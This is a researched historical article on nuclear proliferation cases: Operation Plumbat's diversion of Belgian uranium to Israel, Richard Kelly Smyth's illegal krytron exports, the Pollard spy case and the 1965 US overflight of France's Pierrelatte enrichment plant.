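In November 1968 a freighter left Antwerp for Genoa with 200 tonnes of yellowcake. Two weeks later it docked in Turkey with an empty hold. Israel has always denied any part in the affair, now called Operation Plumbat. But the evidence that it got this uranium is much better than the evidence about Apollo, because the Antwerp shipment involved a contract, a payment and a ship whose movements and owners reporters could trace.

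Reporters did most of the research on the shipment. TIME published *Uranium* in May 1977, and Elaine Davenport, Paul Eddy and Peter Gillman published a book, *The Plumbat Affair*, in 1978. Barbé's *La Belgique et la bombe* (2019) combines that book with the record of a European Parliament debate. Barbé also looked for documents, with little success. The Belgian seller's successor company told him it had no access to papers on the sale, and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, said it had no figures for uranium exports in that period.

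### The Belgian seller and the German buyer

France had restricted Dimona's uranium supply since 1963 and was unlikely to ease the restrictions after the 1967 war. According to the National Security Archive papers, a French Foreign Ministry expert, Jacques Martin, told American diplomats as early as January 1964 that Israel was looking for other suppliers, most likely Belgium and Argentina.

Union Minière, a Belgian company that had mined uranium in the Congo, kept a large stock of it at Olen, near Antwerp. Civilian demand for uranium was still small, and the Société Générale des Minerais (SGM), a sister firm in Brussels that sold Union Minière's minerals, was looking for customers. In March 1968 Denis Dewez, who handled SGM's uranium sales, received an order from Asmara Chemie of Wiesbaden in West Germany, a company he had never heard of.

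Asmara mixed and packaged industrial soaps in a few cramped rooms, and sold decontamination products to the American and West German armies. One of its partners, Herbert Schulzen, had visited Israel in 1964 and had done business there ever since, including selling 300 decontamination kits to the Israeli army. This trading history made Asmara a more convincing front than a newly registered shell company. In 1977 its founder, Herbert Scharf, denied knowing about the uranium deal. That may be true, because he was nearly 70 in 1967 and had handed control to Schulzen.

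TIME dates the contract to 29 March 1968. In other accounts, the two firms were still negotiating price and delivery late that summer, so the March document was probably a preliminary order.

Asmara told SGM that it was going into petrochemicals and needed the uranium as a catalyst. The uranium would first need treatment, and Asmara proposed to send it to a firm in Casablanca. Dewez warned that uranium could not leave the Community, even temporarily, without permission from the European Commission, and that getting permission would be slow.

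Asmara then named a different processor, SAICA of Milan, whose owner was an old friend of Schulzen's. TIME calls SAICA a paint company, while Barbé describes it as a small firm dealing in textile dyes. It had no equipment for handling uranium, and its owner did not know what the treatment was supposed to involve. But because Milan was inside the Community, the change turned the export, on paper, into a transfer between member states. Dewez did not think that sending the cargo by sea counted as taking it out of the Community.

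### The checks and the lies that defeated them

SGM checked the money more thoroughly than anything else. Asmara said the $3.7 million purchase price was already in a Zurich bank, and because this was true, nobody had to lie at this stage. SGM confirmed that the funds were there and then made inquiries about the bank too.

Euratom had to approve the sale. Its supply staff in Brussels reviewed it, not its safeguards staff, who were then moving to Luxembourg. Felix Oboussier, a lawyer with no nuclear training, talked to Dewez, asked for a letter from Asmara confirming the details, and asked Euratom's technical staff whether uranium could serve as a catalyst. They told him the Dutch government had recently acquired some for that purpose. Euratom approved the deal on 30 October 1968.

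The false claim that the uranium would be used as a catalyst got past the only technical check anyone made. Barbé calls the story complete nonsense, which is a little unfair, since uranium oxides can act as catalysts and the Dutch were experimenting with them. But the quantity should have shown that the claim was false, because a catalyst lasts a long time and a soap company trying one out would have needed only kilograms. Barbé suggests that Euratom could have approved about a hundred kilograms, checked where they went, and only then allowed more.

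The second lie was that the uranium would go to Milan and come back to Wiesbaden, which removed the need for the Commission's permission to export. A telephone call to SAICA about its uranium equipment would have exposed the lie, but neither SGM nor Euratom looked into SAICA.

Dewez came close to discovering the truth about Asmara when he proposed a visit to Wiesbaden. Schulzen instead invited him to his own house, which had a swimming pool and a three-car garage. Dewez met several men there and assumed they worked for Asmara.

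According to Barbé, the Belgian government issued its licences without checking who the buyer was. It had some reason to be careful, because the foreign minister, Pierre Harmel, had told the cabinet on 17 March 1967 that India, Israel and Sweden might be the next countries to get nuclear weapons. Belgium had also signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty three months before the ship sailed. But the papers named only a German buyer and an Italian processor, not Israel.

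### The *Scheersberg A*

In August 1968 a Zurich lawyer set up the Biscayne Traders Shipping Corporation under Liberian law, which let foreigners own ships without revealing much about themselves. Its president was Burham Yarisal, a Turkish-born trader. About five weeks later Biscayne bought a small German freighter, the *Scheersberg*, added an "A" to its name and put it under the Liberian flag.

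Yarisal dismissed the old crew and hired another, under a captain who called himself Peter Barrow. They took an ordinary cargo from Germany to Naples, and Yarisal paid the crew off in Rotterdam on 11 November. Barrow stayed on with a third crew, half the normal size.

The freight company Ziegler took the uranium from Olen to Antwerp and treated it as a routine job. The 200 tonnes filled 560 drums, with about 357 kilograms in each. The word "Plumbat" on the drums gave the operation its name. It resembles the Latin for lead, but Barbé found no clear explanation for it.

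The ship left on 17 November. In Barbé's account, it met an Israeli vessel between Cyprus and Turkey, and the crews moved the drums across while two Israeli warships stood guard. Another account places the meeting east of Crete. On 2 December the *Scheersberg A* reached the Turkish port of Iskenderun, riding high in the water, and Barrow told the port authorities that he had come from Naples. The last two pages of the ship's log were missing.

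The evidence for a transfer at sea is indirect. TIME reported scars on the hull that might have come from scraping against another ship. The length of the voyage from Antwerp to Iskenderun, 15 days, also fits a transfer. A freighter making ten or eleven knots covers the roughly 3,400 nautical miles in 13 or 14 days, which leaves about a day to unload and no time for a call at Genoa.

Asmara told SAICA that the contract was off and paid it generous compensation, so SAICA had no reason to complain.

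### Fraud, not theft

SGM sold the uranium and was paid for it, though writers often say that Israel stole it. At $3.7 million for 200 tonnes, the price was $18.50 a kilogram. Argentina had set a minimum of $15 for its own sales to Israel a few years earlier, according to the National Security Archive papers, so SGM seems to have got a fair price. The Community did not lose any property either, because the Euratom treaty gives it ownership of enriched uranium and plutonium but not of natural uranium.

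The buyers obtained the uranium by fraud, lying about the customer, the use, the processor and the destination. This let them avoid asking the Commission to approve an export to Israel, which it might have refused or allowed only with inspections. TIME also attributes the secrecy to concern that an open purchase might push the Soviet Union into supplying nuclear arms to Arab states.

Barbé concludes that SGM broke no law. He leaves open whether anyone at SGM or Union Minière guessed the truth, and there is no evidence that they did. A company with a large stock of unsold uranium and a customer ready to pay had little reason to ask questions.

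### Why the investigations failed

SAICA never sent Euratom the proof of receipt that the rules required. About two months after the ship sailed, Euratom asked SAICA whether the uranium had arrived. TIME reports that SAICA said no, while in Barbé's account Euratom's requests were unsuccessful. Either way, Euratom took about seven months to be sure that the uranium was missing, and for part of that time it blamed the Italian postal service.

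Enrico Jacchia, Euratom's safeguards director, then questioned Asmara. Schulzen replied that Asmara had bought the uranium for a client, who had later decided not to send it to Milan. Asmara's lawyers refused to name the client, saying that Euratom's own charter forbade it to breach commercial confidences.

Asmara had originally said it wanted the uranium for its own factory, so one of its two stories had to be false. But Euratom had no police powers and could not search an office or compel anyone to answer. Only the member states could, so Euratom referred the case to Belgium, Italy and West Germany.

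Barbé dismisses the Belgian and Italian inquiries as jokes. The West German inquiry is harder to judge. TIME says it stopped abruptly and mysteriously soon after it began in 1969, but German police reportedly boarded the *Scheersberg A* about a year after the voyage, when it next entered German waters, and found the same incomplete log. The inquiry may have stopped and restarted, or it may have run out of leads.

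TIME's unnamed sources instead said that the West German government under Kurt-Georg Kiesinger had assured Israel beforehand that it could disguise the purchase as a private German transaction. In return, they said, Israel promised access to its advanced process for separating uranium isotopes. Officials in Bonn would neither confirm nor deny this.

What Israel supposedly offered in return is odd, because Israel seems to have been trying to learn about enrichment at the time. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel’s Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, recount that Israeli scientists and security agents met Gernot Zippe, a pioneer of the gas centrifuge, in the mid-1960s and asked him who supplied centrifuge equipment. West Germany was probably ahead of Israel in this field in 1968. Bonn may still have given a quiet assurance, but the bargain TIME's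 sources described is hard to believe.

The Commission discussed the affair in secret at the end of 1969 and closed the file. According to Barbé, it also decided not to tell the European Parliament, and its annual report to the Parliament did not mention the loss. The Commission appears to have acted out of embarrassment, and nothing in the published record suggests that it was protecting Israel.

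The affair remained secret until April 1977, when Paul Leventhal, a former counsel to a United States Senate committee, disclosed it at a conference in Salzburg. He had learned of it from an indiscreet Euratom official, in 1976 according to Barbé. Community officials confirmed the loss. The catalogue entry for Brunner (1977), *Statement by Dr. Guido Brunner, Member of the Commission*, records that Brunner, the responsible commissioner, answered a question from the Socialist Group in the European Parliament on 10 May. In Barbé's summary, he told members that nobody could make nuclear weapons from this uranium and that controls were now much better.

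The first claim was true only in the sense that yellowcake will not explode. An American expert told TIME much the same thing. But the uranium had probably gone to a reactor built to make plutonium, which can be used in nuclear weapons.

No court ever convicted anyone over the shipment, and Barbé writes that the German and Italian firms escaped prosecution.

### How firm is the link to Israeli intelligence?

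The most direct evidence came from Norway. In July 1973 Israeli agents in Lillehammer killed a Moroccan waiter they had mistaken for a Palestinian militant leader. Norwegian police arrested several of them, including Dan Aerbel, who told his interrogators that he had owned the *Scheersberg A* and that it had carried uranium to Israel. The Norwegians kept this quiet. According to Barbé, Israeli intelligence had asked them to.

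Aerbel's confession may be unreliable. He apparently hoped that the police would free him if he could prove that he worked for the Israeli government, and after returning to Israel he denied having confessed. He replaced Yarisal as president of Biscayne Traders only after the uranium voyage, so he probably knew about the cargo second-hand.

He is still believable, in part because corporate records listed him as president of the company that owned the ship. Also, if the accounts of the police file are accurate, he mentioned the uranium almost four years before Leventhal made the loss public, so he could not have got the story from a newspaper.

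The ship's later movements also suggest a link to Israel. At Christmas 1969, Israeli crews secretly sailed five gunboats out of the French port of Cherbourg. Israel had ordered the boats, but France was holding them under its arms embargo. TIME found that the *Scheersberg A* had almost certainly helped to refuel them in the Atlantic. The ship had passed Gibraltar three days before the escape, and it reached the German port of Brake on 30 December. Biscayne sold it six days later for about $235,000, which was $52,000 less than it had paid. The loss was small compared with the $3.7 million paid for the uranium.

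TIME's sources also said that the Mossad owned the ship. Rafael Eitan, who had visited Apollo that September, reportedly took part in the operation.

This evidence makes it very likely that Israeli intelligence controlled the *Scheersberg A*. No published document records the uranium's delivery to Dimona, but there are strong grounds for inferring that it went there. Israel's reactor ran on natural uranium, its fuel supply was uncertain, and nobody has suggested another customer who could have used the same ship.

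Barbé also wonders whether the CIA missed the shipment or let it through. He has no evidence for either and hopes the archives will eventually show which happened.

### How much fuel and plutonium it could provide

Pure uranium oxide, U₃O₈, is about 85 percent uranium by weight, so 200 tonnes of yellowcake contained at most 170 tonnes of uranium. Impurities and losses in making fuel would have reduced this somewhat.

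How long the shipment would last depended on how often Israel changed the reactor's fuel. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin calculate that the original core held about 8.5 to 9 tonnes and that the reactor ran at about 40 megawatts. They think Israel probably replaced the fuel three times a year, which would use about 27 tonnes of uranium and produce about 10 kilograms of plutonium annually. Each kilogram of uranium would contain 0.39 grams of plutonium when removed. They assume a bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium.

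The method also works for slower schedules. The reactor makes roughly 10 kilograms of plutonium a year in each case, because its output depends mainly on its power. The figure in the last row is slightly lower because fuel left in the reactor longer burns up some of the plutonium it produces.

| Fuel schedule | Uranium used a year | How long 170 tonnes lasts | Total plutonium | Bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
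| Three changes a year | 27 tonnes | 6 years | 66 kg | 13 |
| Two changes a year | 17 to 18 tonnes | 10 years | 95 to 100 kg | 19 or 20 |
| A little over one change a year | 10.5 tonnes | 16 years | about 150 kg | 30 |

The first row has the best support, the testimony of Mordechai Vanunu, a Dimona technician who gave the site's secrets to a British newspaper in 1986. He said that fuel stayed in the reactor for three months. But he arrived only in 1976, and the second row fits both Cohen and Burr's report that Israel reprocessed the core every six months and, given how small the core was, the 1964 Canadian estimate of 16 to 20 tons a year.

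These schedules explain why writers disagree about the shipment. Leventhal said the uranium could run a reactor like Dimona for up to ten years, and according to the cover of the 1978 book, it was enough for twenty bombs. Both estimates are consistent with two fuel changes a year. Barbé's "few dozen" weapons would require leaving the fuel in the reactor much longer, which produces plutonium less suitable for bombs.

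The uranium may have run out sooner than this suggests. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin think Israel raised the reactor's power to about 70 megawatts in the early 1970s and fitted thicker fuel rods. The larger core would have used about 51 tonnes of uranium a year and produced twice as much plutonium. It would also have needed slightly enriched fuel, so the Belgian uranium would first have had to be enriched or mixed with enriched material.

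### Israel's other sources of uranium

Argentina had already supplied Israel with uranium before selling it 80 to 100 tons in 1963. The National Security Archive describes Argentine decrees, found by the researcher Gaby Weber, that authorised the sale of 6 tons to two West German firms in 1960 and 10 tons directly to Israel in 1962. An official of Argentina's atomic commission told Weber that the 6 tons also went to Israel. If so, Israel had bought uranium through West German companies eight years before the Asmara purchase, though on a far smaller scale. The 1962 sale may also have made Israel wary of buying directly, because Argentina announced the deal after Israel had asked for secrecy.

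South Africa later sold Israel 600 tonnes of yellowcake, which Israel secretly imported from the mid-1970s, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel’s Uranium Processing and Enrichment*. Israel could also extract uranium from phosphate rock in the Negev desert, which contains an estimated 30,000 to 60,000 tonnes, but early pilot plants had shown that this would cost too much. The Wisconsin Project's *Heavy Water Cheaters* also lists French-controlled mines in Africa among Israel's early suppliers and says natural uranium was not difficult for Israel to obtain.

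A British diplomat estimated that Israel had bought 190 tons of uranium by 1965. The Belgian shipment was about as large as that total and a third of what Israel later got from South Africa.

The shipment's timing may have mattered more than its size. If Israel changed the reactor's fuel three times a year, its earlier stock of 190 tons of yellowcake would have lasted from 1964 until about the end of 1969. The Belgian uranium would then have lasted until about 1976, by which time South African deliveries had begun. In that case, the operation prevented a gap of several years. If Israel changed the fuel only twice a year, the earlier stock would have lasted into 1973, and the operation was a precaution against a later shortage.

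Israel did not need the Belgian uranium for its first bombs. It had been making weapons-grade plutonium since 1966, and Barbé thinks it probably had a few weapons by 1967. The shipment let it build more without submitting to inspections. Argentina might have sold it more uranium, but the head of the Argentine atomic commission had told American diplomats that future sales would carry safeguards.

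### What changed in safeguards

No outside body was checking Euratom's work in 1968. Lord Goronwy-Roberts, a British Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords in July 1978 (Hansard, 1978) that in 1968 the Euratom states had not ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no agreement accepting safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Euratom and the IAEA signed a verification agreement on 5 April 1973, but it could not take effect until the Community rewrote its own safeguards rules. The new regulation came into force in January 1977, according to a European Commission communication (1977). The reform came mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though officials who knew about the missing uranium may have pressed harder for it. The public scandal did not cause it, since Leventhal did not speak in Salzburg until three months after the regulation came into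 force.

Goronwy-Roberts said that the new controls would make a repetition of the affair "impossible to keep quiet". The promise was carefully limited, because a ship could have unloaded by the time inspectors reported a missing shipment to the IAEA and the news reached the United Nations. Even under the old rules, Euratom had found out by mid-1969 that the uranium was gone, and the Commission's silence afterwards did more to protect the operation than any failure of accounting.

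The new system still treated uranium for non-nuclear purposes more leniently. The IAEA's standard agreement requires a state to report yellowcake exports to countries without nuclear weapons, unless the material is exported for specifically non-nuclear purposes. Asmara's stated use of the uranium as a catalyst would have qualified for this exception.

A similar diversion happened in the 1980s. Britain exported depleted uranium, the leftover from enrichment, to Luxembourg, and learned in November 1984 that someone had diverted it to Israel. Depleted uranium is much less useful for a weapons programme than yellowcake. When a member of parliament asked what the government was doing about it, the minister answered that Euratom was still discussing how to interpret its rules on material transferred for non-nuclear uses (Hansard, 1985).

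## Krytrons: nuclear trigger switches exported illegally from California to Israel

In May 1985, a federal grand jury in Los Angeles indicted Richard Kelly Smyth, an American engineer, for exporting 810 small electronic switches called krytrons to Israel without a licence. Smyth fled before his trial and pleaded guilty sixteen years later, so the export was certainly illegal. It is less clear what Israel did with the switches, or how much Arnon Milchan, the Israeli film producer whose trading company received them, knew about the deal.

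### What a krytron does

A krytron is a gas-filled glass tube, about two inches long, that works as a very fast switch. A small pulse on one electrode makes the gas conduct, and a current of up to several thousand amperes flows almost at once. Early photocopiers, strobe lights and some lasers used krytrons to deliver a strong burst of electricity at an exact moment. The detonators of an implosion bomb also need such a burst, because they must all fire together to squeeze the core evenly. TIME put the price in 1985 at about $75.

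American exporters needed the State Department's approval to sell krytrons abroad. *The New Nuclear Nations* (Spector, 1985) reports that the department rarely gave it, and that officials indicated informally that they would have refused a licence for Israel. A prosecutor later told the court that the government had already refused Smyth one in the mid-1970s.

These controls were not very consistent. MERIP reports that from December 1984 the State Department's export rules no longer listed krytrons separately, and that for nine months anyone could export them almost without restriction. Even the manufacturer, EG&G, did not notice until the summer. A new shipment might therefore have been legal when the grand jury indicted Smyth, though this did not excuse his earlier ones. The government required licences for all krytron exports again in 1986. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official in charge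 of trade security, supported tight controls but called krytrons "a trivial technology at this point."

### Milco and Heli Trading

Smyth had worked for the defence contractor Rockwell for 17 years and advised the US Air Force and NATO. His own company, Milco International of Huntington Beach, was small. The Los Angeles Times' *Engineer Indicted in Export Case Described as Brilliant* reports that Milco had sales of $2.3 million and net income of less than $46,000 in the year to September 1982. The customer for the krytrons was Heli Trading, Milchan's company in Israel, which bought goods for several Israeli defence contractors.

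The most detailed account of the deal comes from Smyth. His plea agreement required him to answer investigators' remaining questions, according to UPI's *U.S. man admits nuke-linked sale to Israel* (2001), and FBI agents interviewed him for two days in April 2002. According to the FBI's report of the interview, released in 2012 with most names blacked out, he had visited Israel 15 to 20 times and knew that Heli was buying the krytrons for Israel's Defence Ministry with the ministry's money. The two sides called the purchase "Pinto".

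Smyth was awaiting sentence, so he had a reason to emphasize other people's roles. But he is believable on this point because Israel had admitted in 1985 that the ministry had the krytrons.

The same report mentions that Smyth met Benjamin Netanyahu, the future prime minister, while Netanyahu worked at Heli. IRmep's *FBI Treasury Customs investigation of MILCO*, a collection of documents and commentary, links to articles that describe Netanyahu as part of a smuggling ring. The released text of the interview does not describe him as taking part in the shipments.

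The plan was to avoid the State Department by sending the krytrons under a general Commerce Department licence, which did not require a certificate naming the final user. According to IRmep, Milco listed them as "pentodes", an ordinary kind of radio tube.

Spector counts fifteen shipments between 1980 and 1983, each of ten to fifty krytrons, though Israel's Defence Ministry dated its purchases from 1979. Fifteen shipments of that size would total at most 750 krytrons, so at least one must have been larger if the total of 810 is right. TIME gave the total as 8,100, which is almost certainly a mistake. Deseret News' *Fugitive faces charges over illegal export* (2001) values the krytrons at about $60,000, which is consistent with 810 at $75 each ($60,750).

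Smyth's lawyer said the deal earned him less than $20,000. Even if the true figure was somewhat higher, it was a poor return for risking prison and a top security clearance. Smyth probably cared more about keeping a major customer. A 2011 biography of Milchan, which IRmep summarizes, claims Milco did 80 percent of its business with him.

The krytrons were apparently not the first restricted goods Smyth had sent to Israel. A former Rockwell vice president told MERIP that in 1972 he learned, from a paper he read upside down on Smyth's desk, that Smyth was about to export a banned rubber compound used in solid rocket fuel. Smyth said it was for Israel. The executive recalled that he thought "What the hell" and changed the subject. MERIP's sources are mostly anonymous, but the FBI's report also mentions orders for propellant chemicals for Israel's missile programme.

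### How the exports came to light

According to a 1992 FBI memorandum quoted by IRmep, people whose names are blacked out repeatedly asked whether Milco had the proper licences, then resigned in July 1982. Burglars broke into Milco's offices the following January, and someone reported it to the FBI. The FBI alerted the Customs Service, which realized in May 1983 that the "tubes" Milco had been exporting were krytrons.

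Smyth may have brought in the investigators himself. Brian Carter, a judge who sat on Milco's board, told the Los Angeles Times that Smyth had called the police and warned the Air Force about a burglary. Carter dated the burglary to 1978 or 1979, but the FBI's date fits the rest of the investigation much better.

In December 1984 prosecutors tried to get Smyth to tell them about Milchan in return for a plea deal. The talks failed, and the grand jury then charged Smyth with 15 illegal exports and 15 false statements. His lawyer admitted that the krytrons had been shipped incorrectly, but said Smyth had looked into the rules and believed he did not need that kind of licence. This is hard to accept, because the government had already refused Smyth permission to send krytrons to Israel.

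### Sixteen years in Spain

The court released Smyth on $100,000 bail. In August 1985, shortly before he was due in court, he and his wife sailed to Catalina Island, off the California coast, and disappeared. Some American intelligence agents told MERIP that he had been murdered, while other reports placed him in Israel.

In fact the couple had flown to Switzerland and then settled in Málaga. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineer Sentenced in Nuclear Trigger Case*, Smyth used his real name, became vice president of the local American Club, and lived on Social Security and gifts from relatives. The American government was apparently paying a pension to a man it was supposed to be looking for, which suggests that the search was not thorough.

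Israel does not seem to have looked after him either, although some reports claim that it gave him money. According to the FBI's report, Israel's Defence Ministry turned down a request for help after the indictment because the two governments were discussing the krytrons.

In 2001 Smyth applied for a bank account, and the bank found the American warrant through a routine check with Interpol. Spanish police arrested him in July, and Spain extradited him in November. In December he pleaded guilty to violating the Arms Export Control Act and making a false statement about one shipment.

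In April 2002 Judge Pamela Rymer sentenced Smyth to 40 months in prison and a $20,000 fine, but let him apply for parole immediately. He was 72 and had suffered two strokes in jail. The prosecutor had asked for five years, arguing that Smyth should not benefit from having hidden until he was old.

### Israel's explanation and the American response

Israel said it had used the krytrons for research on conventional weapons, lasers and medical equipment, and had not known they had been smuggled. An Israeli source quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *State Department, Israelis Deny U.S. Asked to See Nuclear Plants* said the devices "cost only $75 and they are easy to acquire."

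The claim about research may be partly true. Israel's large military electronics industry had a use for fast switches. Spector also points out that 810 krytrons were far more than Israel needed for its nuclear arsenal, which observers then put at 20 to 25 bombs. But he concludes that Israel may well have used some of the krytrons in lasers and others in bombs. They came too late for Israel's first bombs.

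The claim of ignorance is weaker, because a source familiar with the investigation told reporters that the Defence Ministry clearly knew it was getting restricted goods without following the rules. The purchase also had a code name, which an ordinary order for $75 parts would hardly have needed.

Israel returned the krytrons it had not used, about 500 according to MERIP, and promised in writing to keep the rest out of nuclear weapons. That left it with about 310, enough for 25 bombs at a dozen each. A State Department spokesman quoted by Spector said Washington wanted to count the krytrons or see where Israel was using them. The department denied having asked to inspect nuclear sites, and it is unclear whether American officials ever checked the krytrons Israel kept.

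The State Department called Israel cooperative and imposed no penalty. In the same year Washington agreed to a free-trade zone with Israel, let it join research on missile defence, and substantially increased its aid. Charles William Maynes, the editor of *Foreign Policy*, called for a much tougher response in *When Israel Jumped the Nuclear Firebreak* (1985). He wanted American inspections of Israel's Jericho II missiles if Israel could not return illegally obtained parts, and punishment for officials who had knowingly broken American law. He asked how the United States could be firm with Pakistan if it overlooked the same conduct by Israel.

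In practice the American government was not very firm with Pakistan. In June 1984 American customs agents arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani businessman, for trying to send 50 krytrons to Pakistan without a licence. Vaid pleaded guilty, but prosecutors dropped the claim that he was working for Pakistan's bomb programme, and the judge let him go after the few months he had already spent in jail. Congress later approved more aid for Pakistan, which Washington needed against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

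EG&G, the manufacturer, became suspicious when Vaid tried to buy krytrons in person, reportedly in Pakistani dress, and helped the authorities follow his order. Smyth, an American defence consultant with a security clearance, got sixteen times as many from the company, apparently without causing alarm.

### What Milchan has said

Prosecutors never charged Milchan, who later produced *Pretty Woman* and *Fight Club*. He told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in 2000 that he had no part in the krytron deal but had let the Israeli government trade through his company.

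In November 2013, Milchan spoke further about his work for LAKAM on the Israeli programme *Uvda*. Jewish Journal's *The spy turned big-shot Hollywood producer* (2013) gives translated excerpts. According to the programme, at the peak of this work he ran 30 companies in 17 countries as cover for the bureau. He also described befriending a German engineer who took secret plans for a nuclear facility home and left them on his dining table so that someone could photograph them while he was out. Milchan said that money never works with someone so senior. However, it had worked with Frauenknecht at Sulzer, although he also sympathized with Israel.

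In the interview, Milchan still denied knowing about the krytron order or even what the switches were, although news reports often treat the interview as a confession to the deal. Robert Bonner, the former US Attorney in Los Angeles, told the programme that Milchan did know. Milchan's account is not quite consistent, because he also recalled telling Shimon Peres in 1985, "I asked, they sent," though he may have meant Milco's business in general. He said he had cut off contact with Smyth at Israel's request.

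### Jonathan Pollard and the end of LAKAM

In November 1985, three months after Smyth vanished, the FBI arrested Jonathan Pollard, a civilian intelligence analyst for the US Navy. LAKAM, by then under Rafi Eitan, had been running him since 1984. Pollard regularly carried classified papers out of his office for Israeli agents to copy. These were mainly intelligence documents rather than designs, on subjects such as Syrian air defences, Soviet arms shipments and the Palestine Liberation Organization's headquarters. They improved Israel's knowledge of its enemies but did not give it the means to build a weapon.

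Israel at first described the operation as unauthorized, then apologized. It closed LAKAM because Pollard's arrest had compromised the bureau (The Jewish Press, 2013). Pollard pleaded guilty, and in 1987 he received a life sentence. He served 30 years and moved to Israel in 2020.

American suspicion continued after the bureau closed. In June 2026, NBC News reported that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had raised its rating of the Israeli espionage threat to "critical", its highest level, according to Arab News' *Pentagon raises threat of Israeli spying to ‘critical’* (2026). Both governments officially deny the report.

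### Why Pollard got life and Smyth got 40 months

American friendship with Israel helps explain why Washington kept increasing its aid and why no Israeli official went to an American prison in either case. It cannot explain why the two men received different sentences, because both were helping Israel.

Much of the difference comes from the law. Smyth had sold an unclassified commercial product without a permit, which carried a maximum of two years in prison for each export. Pollard had given defence secrets to a foreign government, for which American law allows a life sentence even if that government is an ally. His documents could also reveal how the United States collected its intelligence, and officials feared that some might reach the Soviet Union. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, told the court that he found it hard to conceive of a greater harm to national security. The krytrons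 contributed more directly to Israel's ability to make nuclear weapons, but exporting them exposed no American secrets.

Smyth also gained from the delay. If a court had convicted him in 1985, when the affair was front-page news, he might have received a longer sentence, though surely nothing close to life.

The case of Ben-Ami Kadish suggests that a long delay before prosecution can lead to a lighter sentence, even when the secrets are serious. Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal, lent classified weapons documents to Yosef Yagur, an Israeli consular official who was also one of Pollard's handlers. Yagur left the United States when the FBI arrested Pollard, according to The New York Sun's *FBI Claims a Confession in Israel Spy Case*, but prosecutors did not charge Kadish until 2008. He pleaded guilty to acting as an unregistered agent of Israel. By then he was in his eighties, and the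 judge fined him $50,000 but did not send him to prison.

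## Cases between other allies: France, Pakistan, Indonesia and the United States

The United States was the victim in several of the Israeli cases, but it had been spying on France's nuclear programme since 1946. France also collected American aerospace secrets. Pakistan got its enrichment technology from an engineer who copied centrifuge designs in the Netherlands. In 2024 South Korea accused Indonesian engineers of taking data on a fighter the two countries were developing together.

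### The flight over Pierrelatte

On 16 July 1965 Captain Joseph Smith of the US Air Force took off from Ramstein, West Germany, in an RF-101 Voodoo reconnaissance jet. According to Time, he had told French air traffic control half an hour earlier that he was going to the Rhône valley to train. He flew over the town of Pierrelatte at 2,000 feet. On his second pass a French Vautour interceptor pulled up at his wingtip. He made two more passes and flew back.

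France was building a plant at Pierrelatte to enrich uranium for its weapons by gaseous diffusion. In this process, pumps push uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing U-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly more often, but each barrier raises the ratio of U-235 to U-238 by at most 0.43 percent. Enriching natural uranium to 90 percent U-235 takes about 1,700 stages even in theory, and the pumps use an enormous amount of electricity.

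The electricity supply is therefore a good guide to how much such a plant can produce. The National Security Archive describes how American analysts studied photographs of the transformers at Chinese nuclear plants to estimate their power use and output of nuclear material. Low-level pictures of Pierrelatte could have supported a similar estimate for France. They would not have helped anyone build a diffusion plant, because the hard part is making the barriers, which an aircraft cannot photograph, and the United States had its own diffusion plants.

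The Americans at first denied the overflight and said a storm had apparently forced the aircraft to change course. This explanation was weak because a French officer at the base in Germany had received the aircraft's 175 photographs when it landed. On 23 July, the American chargé d'affaires in Paris, Robert MacBride, apologised to Charles Lucet of the French Foreign Ministry and promised it would not happen again. Lucet replied that France considered the matter closed, as The Press' *U.S. Apologises to France* (1965) reports.

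The flight may have been an accident. *An accident that almost broke up NATO*, by the aviation blogger fighterwriter101 (2015), gives the American side, based on the recollections of Smith and of Don Karges, the officer who chose the route. Bad weather over northern France and Germany had made them look for another training area, and they picked a thinly populated stretch of the Rhône. France had marked Marcoule, its plutonium centre 25 kilometres to the south, as restricted airspace, but had left Pierrelatte off the charts it gave the Americans to avoid drawing attention to it. In this account, only a couple of dozen of the photographs showed Pierrelatte, and Smith's one offence was flying at 2,500 feet when the minimum was 3,000.

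Newspapers reported the flight and the apology in July 1965, so Smith's memory or his notes were wrong in dating the flight to 16 April. The blog uses his date because he documented everything thoroughly.

The rest of the story is more believable. A pilot on a secret mission would probably not have named the Rhône valley in his flight plan, or kept taking photographs with a French fighter beside him. A big new industrial site is an obvious practice target for a reconnaissance pilot, which would explain the four passes. The false story about the storm looks bad, but a press officer who knew nothing about the flight could have written it. On balance, a training flight seems more likely than a planned spying mission.

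The Istanbul newspaper Yeni Gazete gave a very different account in *The Capture of the CIA in the Act in France* (1965), which survives as a clipping in the CIA's files. The article claimed, without giving a source, that American aircraft had often changed course to photograph Pierrelatte and that the French secret service had been waiting to catch one in the act.

Whatever Smith was doing, his government was certainly spying on the French nuclear programme. *U.S. Intelligence and the French Nuclear Weapons Program* (Richelson, 2006) published more than 30 declassified documents on the subject. In April 1945, an American and British unit entered a part of Germany that French forces were about to occupy and seized leading German nuclear scientists and an experimental reactor, partly to keep them from France. In 1946, American intelligence officers drew up fifteen questions about the French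 programme and passed on a rumour that some French scientists were willing to sell atomic know-how to "one of the smaller nations."

By the 1960s the Americans were using satellites, drones, intercepted messages and ships stationed near the French test site in the Pacific. They also flew a U-2 spy plane from the aircraft carrier *Ranger* over French nuclear targets. Station HYPO's *August 3, 1963, First U-2 Flight Off an Aircraft Carrier* (2025) dates these flights to 19 and 23 May 1964. Cloud covered many of the targets on the first flight, but the second photographed all of them. Richelson puts the flights in 1966, but Station HYPO gives exact days and quotes the after-action report, so 1964 is probably right.

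In June 1967, less than two years after MacBride's apology, an American satellite photographed Pierrelatte. By then this type of satellite could photograph details about two feet across. It gave Washington much of the information a low-flying Voodoo could, without entering French airspace.

Part of the reason was worry about where French technology might go next. In May 1964 the State Department told the White House that it had seen no sign of France seeking German or Italian help with Pierrelatte (Read 1964, *NSAM 241 on Report on French Gaseous Diffusion Plant*). It asked to end the special reporting that the White House had ordered on the question, although ordinary intelligence reporting would continue. The worry was reasonable, because France had already helped Israel towards a bomb at Dimona, and a West German share in an enrichment plant would have alarmed the Soviet Union far more.

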